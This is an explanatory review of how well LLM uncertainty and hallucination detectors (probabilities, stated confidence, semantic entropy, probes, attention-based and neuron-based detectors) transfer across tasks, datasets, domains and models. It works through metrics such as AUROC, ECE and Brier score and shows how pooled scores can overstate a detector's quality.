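# How well model uncertainty signals transfer across domains, languages and post-training

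## Kinds of uncertainty signal and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model answers a question by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so readers need more than the prose to tell them apart. An uncertainty signal is a number that researchers compute from a model's outputs or internal activations to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. A detector uses such a signal to flag answers that are wrong, unsupported or dishonest.

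A system with a good detector can hold back a doubtful answer or send the question to a person. But people usually tune a detector on one kind of data and use it on another. For example, they may build it on trivia questions, because those come with answer keys, and then use it on questions about case law. A detector's source is the data used to train or tune it, and its target is the data it is later used on. A signal transfers if it still works on the target.

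Developers publish little that would help outsiders judge a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

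### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it reads | Access it needs | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model judges a given answer | Token probabilities, or many samples | None, though a few examples in the prompt help |
| Stated confidence | A percentage or phrase in the reply | Text | None |
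| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across repeated answers | Text, or token probabilities for the original version | None |
| Probe | Internal activations | The model's internals | Needed for training |

Token probability comes free with every answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product over its $T$ tokens:

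$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores 0.35, while a one-token answer with the same token probability scores 0.9. The usual fix is to take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings the ten-token answer back to 0.9. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out that this assumes long answers are no less certain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. They also describe a deeper problem, which is that a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", and so appear uncertain even though the two sentences mean the same thing. Another obstacle is that many commercial services do not provide token probabilities.

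P(True) avoids the wording problem by using a multiple-choice question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer a question, then gave them the question and the proposed answer and asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "true" option. Without examples in the prompt, it tended to be near 50%, whatever the answer. Adding examples from the same task brought the probabilities closer to the actual rate of correct answers, but did less to improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. So although P(True) needs no training, it can still depend on the task its prompt examples come from.

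Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, because the model writes it down. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried two formats on each of five models: a numerical probability, and a phrase from a list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". In one version, they used a survey of 123 people to turn the phrases into numbers. Researchers can also train a model to state its confidence. In one version of the experiments in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as confidence labels than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest". Prompts and training can shape a stated confidence as they can any other model output.

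Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks. On the easiest tasks, confidence was lower than accuracy. A correction fitted on the easiest tasks would therefore raise confidence on hard ones, where it is already too high.

Semantic entropy is the remedy that Kuhn and colleagues proposed for the wording problem. The method samples several answers to one question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together when each implies the other (a second, much smaller model does the checking). It adds up the probabilities within each group $c$ and computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups:

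$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these wordings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the entropy over meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, is only 0.33. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that the method works about as well without token probabilities, by counting how many of ten sampled answers have each meaning. It requires ten extra answers per question and cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

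Probes leave the output aside and work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, use this form:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{v}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{h}} + b)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is a weighted average of the activations across layers at a single token, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets $\mathbf{v}$, $b$ and the layer weights. To get the labels, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and mark each reply right or wrong.

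People who expect probes to transfer poorly usually do so because probes need labels. Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods across 30 combinations of task and model. Semantic entropy was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. A classifier on the model's final activations did much worse, and worse still when its training questions came from a different dataset. But they tested only one simple probe design, which read a single layer, so the result doesn't settle what a better probe could do.

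A signal that doesn't use labels can also fail to transfer. If someone looks at a batch of answers and decides to trust everything above 0.8, they have tuned the signal on a source, and a score of 0.8 may indicate a different level of reliability on the target.

### Ranking and calibration

An uncertainty score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the scale. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often answers are right. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers that score 80% are right. The literature does not use these terms consistently, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" to mean discrimination as defined here.

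The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For detectors that score error instead of correctness, wrong answers should get the higher scores. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. For example, halving every score doesn't change the AUROC, but a detector that used to give 90% to answers that were right 90% of the time now gives them 45%.

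For calibration the common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while others divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

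A worse problem is that a detector can have an ECE of zero without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and the detector returns 70% for every answer. All the answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. This happened in the experiments of Kyriakou and colleagues, where a baseline built only on the model's accuracy on the training questions had an average ECE of 0.04. That was much better than the 0.12 of the trained probe, tested in the language of its training data, but the baseline's AUROC was 0.50 and the probe's was 0.82.

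The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. The constant guess of 70% scores 0.21, and a detector that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would score 0. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to grade the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 four-way multiple-choice questions. Picking an option at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

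The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration, so it should be reported with AUROC to help identify which of the two has failed. Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, the model's ranking of questions largely carried over to arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.928 compared with 0.864 on trivia. But its probabilities did not carry over, and its Brier score on arithmetic was 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training data included arithmetic.

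A low score on the target can mean that the detector transferred poorly or that the target questions are hard for any detector to judge. Comparing the score with that of a detector trained on the target can distinguish the two. On a task of guessing the last word of a passage, the model trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.606. Training that included the task raised the AUROC to 0.853, so most of the shortfall came from the transfer to a new task.

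### Three ways the data can change

This concern predates chatbots. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that the calibration of image and text classifiers worsened as the test data became less like the training data. Adjusting the probabilities on held-out data from the training distribution helped only when the difference was small.

"Moved away" can refer to several kinds of change, which cause different problems. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) give the standard definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Let $x$ be the detector's input and let $y$ indicate whether the answer is right.

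In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ differs between source and target while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. This mainly harms discrimination. For example, a perfectly calibrated detector that gives half the source answers 0.9 and the other half 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90. If the target questions are more ambiguous, the same detector might give half the answers 0.6 and half 0.4 and still be perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC would fall to 0.60 while its ECE stayed at zero. A real probe can do worse because it has only learned an approximation that fits the source data, so its probabilities may also be off on unfamiliar inputs.

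In prior probability shift, the share of right answers changes but $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same, meaning that right and wrong answers each look as they did before. AUROC doesn't change, because it measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each, but the signal is no longer calibrated.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between signal and correctness, and it can damage both calibration and ranking. Afrin and Shihab construct an example in which a detector scores half the answers 0.75 and the other half 0.25. On the source, each score equals the fraction of those answers that are correct. On the target, the mix of scores is the same and overall accuracy is still 50%, but answers scored 0.75 are right a quarter of the time and answers scored 0.25 are right three quarters of the time. The average calibration error rises from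 0 to 0.5, and the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.25, which is worse than guessing.

Real changes of subject or language are rarely so clear-cut. Kyriakou and colleagues found that discrimination fell fairly steadily as the target language grew more distant from the source, while calibration varied with no such pattern. They attribute the fall in discrimination to changed inputs and the variation in calibration to the model's lower accuracy in some languages. This interpretation fits the definitions, but they did not test it separately.

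### Silent failure

The second kind of shift is easy to miss, so an example may help. Suppose a detector labels 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones "high", and the rest "low". These rates never change. We run it on 1,000 answers from a model that is right 80% of the time, and then on 1,000 answers where the same model is right only 20% of the time.

| | Source, 80% accuracy | Target, 20% accuracy |
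|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored high | 640 of 800 | 160 of 200 |
| Wrong answers scored high | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 |
| Share of high-scored answers that are right | 640 of 680 (94%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |
| Share of low-scored answers that are right | 160 of 320 (50%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A "high" label corresponds to a probability of 94% on the source but only 50% on the target. If the two labels keep their source probabilities of 94% and 50%, ECE rises from zero to 0.44 and the Brier score from 0.12 to 0.31. The detector itself hasn't changed and ranks answers as well as before, so a researcher who reported only AUROC would call the transfer a complete success. But a user who still reads "high" as 94% is misled, and can't tell this from the score on any one answer.

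A silent failure occurs when a detector keeps giving plausible scores after they have stopped tracking correctness. In the example, the level of the scores is no longer reliable, though high scores still pick out the better answers. In the reversed example from Afrin and Shihab, the order of the scores is wrong too. Unlike most software, a probe has no way of stopping when it meets input it can't handle, because its formula turns any activations into a plausible number between 0 and 1.

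Across many answers, the share with a high score falls from 68% to 32%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to estimate the new accuracy $a$ from this share without marking any target answers. If the detector still gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, then $0.8a + 0.2(1-a) = 0.32$, so $a = 0.2$.

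This inference assumes that the rates stay fixed, but a fall to 32% could equally come from a change in the rates, and in the reversed example the mix of scores doesn't change. Afrin and Shihab prove that without some assumption about how the target relates to the source, no method working from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration. They also tested the assumption of fixed rates on real data, using eight small models to score another model's answers in eight subject areas, from arithmetic to summaries. A correction based on that assumption made the Brier score worse than leaving the scores alone in 49% of 448 transfers between areas. Fitting a single scaling factor to 16 labelled answers from the target made it worse in only 9%.

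## Hallucination detectors for answers based on retrieved documents

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up documents and a model writes its answer from the retrieved text. This reduces errors, but models still make claims that contradict the documents or don't appear in them. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination, even if the unsupported claim happens to be true. A RAG detector therefore only has to judge whether the documents support the answer, which requires no factual knowledge. One might expect that ability to carry over from one kind of document to another.

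Much of the evidence comes from a single dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Human annotators marked the unsupported passages in each answer. The dataset covers three tasks. In question answering, the model answers an everyday question from three retrieved passages. In summarisation, it condenses a news article. In data-to-text writing, it describes a restaurant or bar from customer reviews and a JSON record, which lists fields and their values.

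Hallucinations appeared in 69% of data-to-text answers, compared with 29% in question answering and 30% in summarisation. For LLaMA-2 7B alone, the rates were 86%, 52% and 46%. The data-to-text rate is higher partly because models often read an empty field as "no", which the annotators counted as a hallucination.

### How ReDeEP and SAPLMA work

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector based on the idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too much on what it learned in training and too little on the retrieved documents. The detector computes two scores for each token of the answer.

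The external context score uses attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each selected head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of document tokens that get the most attention and averages their final-layer activations. It then measures how similar this average is to the activation of the current answer token. A low score suggests that the model did not attend to the relevant text or did not retain information from it.

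The parametric knowledge score uses feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of what they learn in training. ReDeEP converts the activations just before and just after such a layer into next-token probabilities, and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A large difference means that the layer has added a lot of its own. The hallucination score for an answer $r$ averages the weighted difference between the two scores over its tokens:

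$$H(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r}\Bigl(\alpha \sum_{l \in F} P_t^{\,l} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{\,l,h}\Bigr)$$

$P$ is the parametric knowledge score, $E$ is the external context score, $F$ is the set of selected layers and $A$ is the set of selected heads. ReDeEP needs labelled answers to choose the heads, layers and weights, although it does not train a classifier on activations. Sun and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset and model. For LLaMA-3 8B, they used 3 heads and 30 layers on RAGTruth, but one head and one layer on Dolly, a smaller RAG dataset.

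SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a more conventional probe trained on labelled answers. Sun and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth answers from LLaMA-2 7B, where a higher detector score means a hallucination is more likely. They reported an AUROC of 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 for ReDeEP, pooled across RAGTruth's three tasks.

### Why the pooled scores were too high

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, ran the detectors again and scored each task separately. They also tried a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-2 7B:

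| Detector | All tasks pooled | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Flag all data-to-text answers | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every detector scores higher on the pooled data than on any single task. ReDeEP does worse than guessing on data-to-text answers, yet its pooled score looks respectable. A rule that doesn't examine the answers at all comes within 0.02 of that pooled score.

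A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two tasks with 1,000 answers each. In task A 86% of the answers contain a hallucination, and in task B 48% do. A detector gives every answer in A a score of 1 and every answer in B a score of 0. Within each task all the scores tie, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 1,340 hallucinated answers and 660 supported ones, which make 884,400 pairs:

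| Hallucinated answer from | Supported answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 860 × 520 = 447,200 | 1 |
| B | A | 480 × 140 = 67,200 | 0 |
| Same task | Same task | 860 × 140 + 480 × 520 = 370,000 | ½ |

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{447{,}200 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 370{,}000}{884{,}400} \approx 0.71$$

The detector gets this score only because the tasks have different error rates. If both tasks had a 48% error rate, its pooled AUROC would be 0.5. The error rate of a single task doesn't affect AUROC, but pooling tasks with different error rates lets a detector predict errors from which task an answer belongs to.

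The real test set has 150 LLaMA-2 7B answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the question-answering answers and 51 of the summaries. The rule of flagging every data-to-text answer catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 supported ones, and its AUROC is again 0.71. AUROC measures how often a detector ranks a hallucinated answer above a supported one, and only 27% of these pairs come from within one task. The scores in the table imply that ReDeEP correctly ranks about 55% of the within-task pairs and about 80% of the pairs that mix two tasks, compared with 50% and 79% for the rule. So nearly all of ReDeEP's apparent performance comes from telling tasks apart.

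Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the final-layer activations of LLaMA-2 7B to recognise the JSON task, and it did so perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. A hallucination probe trained on the pooled data can therefore easily find the format cue, and will lower its training error by using it. The result doesn't prove that any particular hallucination detector uses this cue.

The logistic regression did better than guessing on all three tasks, so the activations hold some information about hallucination, but less than the pooled score of 0.80 suggests.

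### Moving the detectors to other data

A detector that has learned to recognise a task should fail when the task changes. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this first on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They had LLaMA-2 7B answer the questions, and a larger model marked its answers against the reference answers. After training on RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.51 on SQuAD and SAPLMA scored 0.55. Logistic regression trained on SQuAD reached 0.69, so most of its shortfall came from the transfer. ReDeEP scored 0.52 both with settings from RAGTruth and in the team's ordinary SQuAD test, so the transfer does not explain its low score.

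The datasets differ in how they label errors as well as in their text. RAGTruth annotators looked for any unsupported passage in a fairly long answer, while the SQuAD labels depend on whether the answer matches a reference answer. Some of the drop may come from this change in what counts as an error, which is closer to concept shift than to a change in inputs alone.

The team also trained detectors on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another. Four kinds of classifier and six pairs of tasks made 24 transfers for LLaMA-2 7B, and 21 of them gave an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56. The other three all used SAPLMA, which reached 0.65 when trained on summaries and tested on data-to-text. Results were slightly better for LLaMA-3 8B, where a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.63 on question answering after training on data-to-text.

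These classifiers were often weak on their own task too, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.71. The team chose the layers and settings that performed best on the pooled data, which favours signals that distinguish one task from another. The experiment is therefore good evidence against these detectors, but weaker evidence that no hallucination signal could transfer between tasks.

One of the four classifiers shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features. It flagged every answer in five of its six transfers and all but one in the sixth. On data-to-text answers its AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance, even though its recall of 100% (it caught every hallucination) and precision of 82% (82% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated) look excellent.

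ReDeEP's settings can also fail to transfer between datasets. With LLaMA-3 8B, its AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 when the settings were chosen on Dolly instead. But a score pooled across RAGTruth's tasks can stay high as long as the detector still separates the tasks, so the small drop is weak evidence that it still detects hallucinations.

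Dubanowska and colleagues recommend that researchers define the kind of hallucination they want to detect, then compare their detector with crude rules based on features of the dataset and with simple linear probes. Researchers should tune on one dataset and test on another, even when the method needs no training. They should also check that the detector handles logic such as negation, a known false cue for truth probes, and that it can locate the wrong part of an answer. The team prefers narrow detectors, such as one that checks whether a model knows a given person or place, to another general one.

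Reporting results for each task separately would have exposed the problem earlier. Niu and colleagues reported them this way in the original RAGTruth paper, and some newer work does too. For example, *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives results for each task alongside their plain average.

### Probes on a separate observer model

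Linear probes have since done much better on the same dataset. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses activations from an "observer", a second model that reads the documents, the question and the finished answer but generates no text. The probe averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over all the answer's tokens and compresses the average to 512 numbers, which logistic regression turns into a probability of hallucination. Because the observer needs only text, the same probe can check answers from a commercial model whose internals are not available.

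The probes had pooled AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth with four different observers. Pooling raised these scores too, but they were still high without it. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 when pooled and 0.859 when averaged over the three tasks. Summarisation was the hardest task, with scores from 0.77 to 0.84 depending on the observer.

Rathmayr and colleagues then applied the probes to HaluEval, another hallucination dataset, without any further training:

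| HaluEval task | AUROC across four observers |
|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.84–0.94 |
| Dialogue | 0.68–0.80 |
| Summarisation | 0.64–0.70 |

All of these are well above 0.5. The low dialogue scores could be due to the lack of dialogue in RAGTruth. But RAGTruth does contain summaries, and the probes still lost 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization, so a detector may not transfer even when both datasets include a task with the same name.

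The question-answering result is less impressive than it looks. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how HaluEval's creators prompted GPT-3.5 to write the wrong answers instead of collecting natural mistakes. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) found that the correct answers are mostly short names, while the wrong ones are mostly long sentences. Word count alone had an AUROC of 0.97 on 10,000 HaluEval answers, higher than any of the observer probes.

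The probes could have learned to use answer length from RAGTruth, where length alone scores 0.71 on question answering. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length across RAGTruth as a whole, the best probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881. They did not run that test on HaluEval, so it is unclear how much of the transfer there comes from detecting whether the documents support the answer.

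One likely reason for the gap between these probes and the earlier ones on RAGTruth itself is that Dubanowska and colleagues trained their linear probes on the last token only, whereas an unsupported detail can appear anywhere in an answer. In a smaller test by Rathmayr and colleagues, averaging over the whole answer gave AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-to-last token.

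The observer probes also had more training data and were less able to memorise it. They trained on 15,090 answers from six models. A probe that reads LLaMA-2 7B's own activations can train only on that model's answers, about 2,500 of them, or roughly a third of that if it trains on one task. Even 15,090 answers can be too few for an unrestricted probe. Before compression, one probe separated its training answers almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on the test set. Compression raised the test score to 0.89, and stronger regularisation (a penalty on large weights) worked about as well.

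Their training labels also matched the task. When Rathmayr and colleagues instead trained probes on whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, without any documents, the AUROC on RAGTruth was only 0.64 to 0.72, despite at least six times as much data. Those probes differed in other ways, including the lack of compression, but their AUROC was still at least 0.08 lower than that of uncompressed probes trained on labels that matched the task.

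The two teams used different target datasets, so their transfer scores can't be compared directly. Nobody has run the observer probes on the SQuAD answers where the earlier detectors failed.

Changing the model that writes the answers did little harm to the ranking, as leaving one of the six models out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. But a fixed cut-off was less reliable. At a cut-off of 50%, the best probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 on the pooled data but only about 0.40 on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where about one answer in ten contains a hallucination. F1 tends to fall when errors are rare, but a user who keeps the same cut-off would still get many more false alarms for each hallucination caught.

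### Detectors based on attention

Volodichev and colleagues tested several published detectors that use attention patterns. Their benchmark was HaluBench, which has six sources on subjects ranging from Covid research to company filings. They first removed the link between length and correctness in the HaluEval part. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, read each document and answer. The team then fitted each detector on about 150 labelled answers from one source and tested it on all six.

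| Detector | What it measures | What the labels decide | Average loss on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Attention from each token to the one before | Nothing | At most 0.01 |
| INTRYGUE | Uncertainty about the next token, adjusted by attention in heads that copy text | How many heads to use | At most 0.01 |
| LLM-Check | Attention from each token to itself | Which layer to use | 0.05 |
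| TOHA | The network of attention links between tokens | Which heads to use | 0.06 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the documents compared with attention to the answer so far | Which heads to use, up to 10 | 0.15 |

Lookback Lens fell to 0.51 on average, which is chance, probably because it has so many attention heads to choose from. Qwen3-8B has 1,152, and when a method picks the best few using 150 examples, some will look good by luck or because of a quirk of the source. On the RAGTruth part of the benchmark, Lookback Lens scored anywhere from 0.31 to 0.88 depending on which source was used to choose its heads, while INTRYGUE stayed between 0.82 and 0.89. INTRYGUE uses labels only to set the number of heads. Researchers can identify the heads that copy text without any hallucination labels, by giving the model repeated sequences of random tokens.

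However, the team tested a simplified Lookback Lens that averages a few attention heads instead of training a probe on all of them, so the result may not apply to the original. The samples were also small, with 138 to 166 test answers per source.

A detector can lose little in transfer and still perform poorly. RAUQ has no fitting step, so the choice of fitting source can't lower its score, but its average AUROC was only 0.66. INTRYGUE scored about 0.9 on RAGTruth and HaluEval but only 0.38 to 0.41 on DROP, a set of questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Even when fitted on DROP itself, it scored 0.39. Supported answers in DROP tend to get higher hallucination scores than unsupported ones, and fitting can't correct this because the labels can change only the number of heads, not the direction of the score. Fitting on all six sources at once didn't help either. INTRYGUE still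 scored 0.41 on DROP, and Lookback Lens averaged 0.48 overall. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, no detector scored above 0.53, whichever source it was fitted on.

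## One detector across law, finance, science and code

A RAG detector can compare an answer with a document. When a model answers without documents, a detector has to rely on signs of error in the model itself. If those signs are the same for every subject, developers can train a detector on trivia, which is easy to mark, and use it on legal or financial questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested this on a type of detector that reads a small number of individual neurons.

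### What hallucination neurons are

Each feed-forward layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. For every token, a neuron computes one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that number and adds the result to the layer's output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute unusually much when a model gives a false answer. They define the contribution of neuron $j$ at token $t$ as

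$$c_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_t \rVert}$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the neuron's fixed vector and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the output of the whole layer. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 1. If the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's contribution is 0.05.

Gao and colleagues asked each model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They averaged each neuron's contribution over the tokens that state the answer, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight, usually less than 0.1% of the total, are the "hallucination neurons".

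These detectors kept some of their accuracy on other question sets. For Llama-3.3-70B, the detector trained on TriviaQA correctly judged 83% of new trivia answers, 74% of answers to biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 67% of answers to general questions (NQ-Open). Guessing would give 50%. On questions about things that don't exist, it reached 97%, but the detector for Llama-3.1-8B reached only 43%. This test may be easier than it looks, since a detector built on randomly chosen neurons reached 81% for Mistral-7B. The only correct response is to say that the thing doesn't exist, so a detector could do well just by telling refusals from answers.

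### Six domains and five models

Vaddi and Vaddi chose domains that are much further apart:

| Domain | Dataset | Task | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Free text |
| Law | CaseHOLD | Identify the holding (the legal ruling) of a case | 5 options |
| Finance | FinancialPhraseBank | Label the sentiment of a financial text | 3 labels |
| Science | ARC-Challenge | Answer a school science question | 4 options |
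| Morality | ETHICS | Make an everyday moral judgement | 2 labels |
| Code | Devign | Decide whether code has a security flaw | 2 labels |

They gave 1,000 questions from each dataset to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their version of the contribution score leaves out the division by the layer's output and keeps the sign of the activation. For each model they trained one detector per domain and tested it on all six domains, using held-out questions for its own. These are the AUROCs averaged over the five models, with each detector's own domain in bold:

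| Trained on | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
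| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The mean is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, a transfer gap of 0.220. The gap ranges from 0.160 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini. The code detectors barely work even on code, so their results provide little evidence about transfer. Without code, the means are 0.823 and 0.590, and the gap is slightly larger at 0.233.

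The averages are more reliable than the individual results. Llama-3.1-8B's morality test had only 26 answers, and the detector trained on trivia beat the one trained on morality there, with an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.805. Vaddi and Vaddi also give two AUROCs for some detectors. Llama's finance detector scores 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness check, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.529 to 0.777. The robustness figures average 0.793 within a domain, so the overall gap doesn't depend on which set is right.

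### A change of subject or a change of task

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons. But their domains differ in task as well as subject. In the finance task, the model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral in tone, and an "error" is a label that disagrees with the annotators, which few people would call a hallucination. If a trivia detector fails on this task, the reason could be the financial subject matter, the switch from recalling facts to labelling text, or the switch from free text to three fixed labels.

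Detectors transfer fairly well only between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. For Mistral-7B they were 0.873 and 0.845, close to the scores of detectors trained on the target domain. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because legal and scientific questions both need structured reasoning. However, these are also the only two multiple-choice tasks of the six, so both detectors may be picking up signs of uncertainty between options. Detectors don't transfer between morality and code, which share a two-label format, but the code detectors are too weak for this to be a good test of whether a shared format helps.

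Across the five models, 42 of the 150 transfers between domains have an AUROC below 0.5. The lowest is 0.210, for Nemotron-Mini-4B's code detector on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that neurons which signal errors in one domain signal correct answers in another. A simpler explanation might instead be the kind of errors a model makes. If its moral errors are mostly acceptable acts that it calls wrong, any neuron that tracks the label "wrong" will also track error. A detector that happens to give that neuron positive or negative weight can then score far above or far below 0.5. Consistent with this, transfers to morality vary more than transfers to any other domain, from 0.210 to 0.876.

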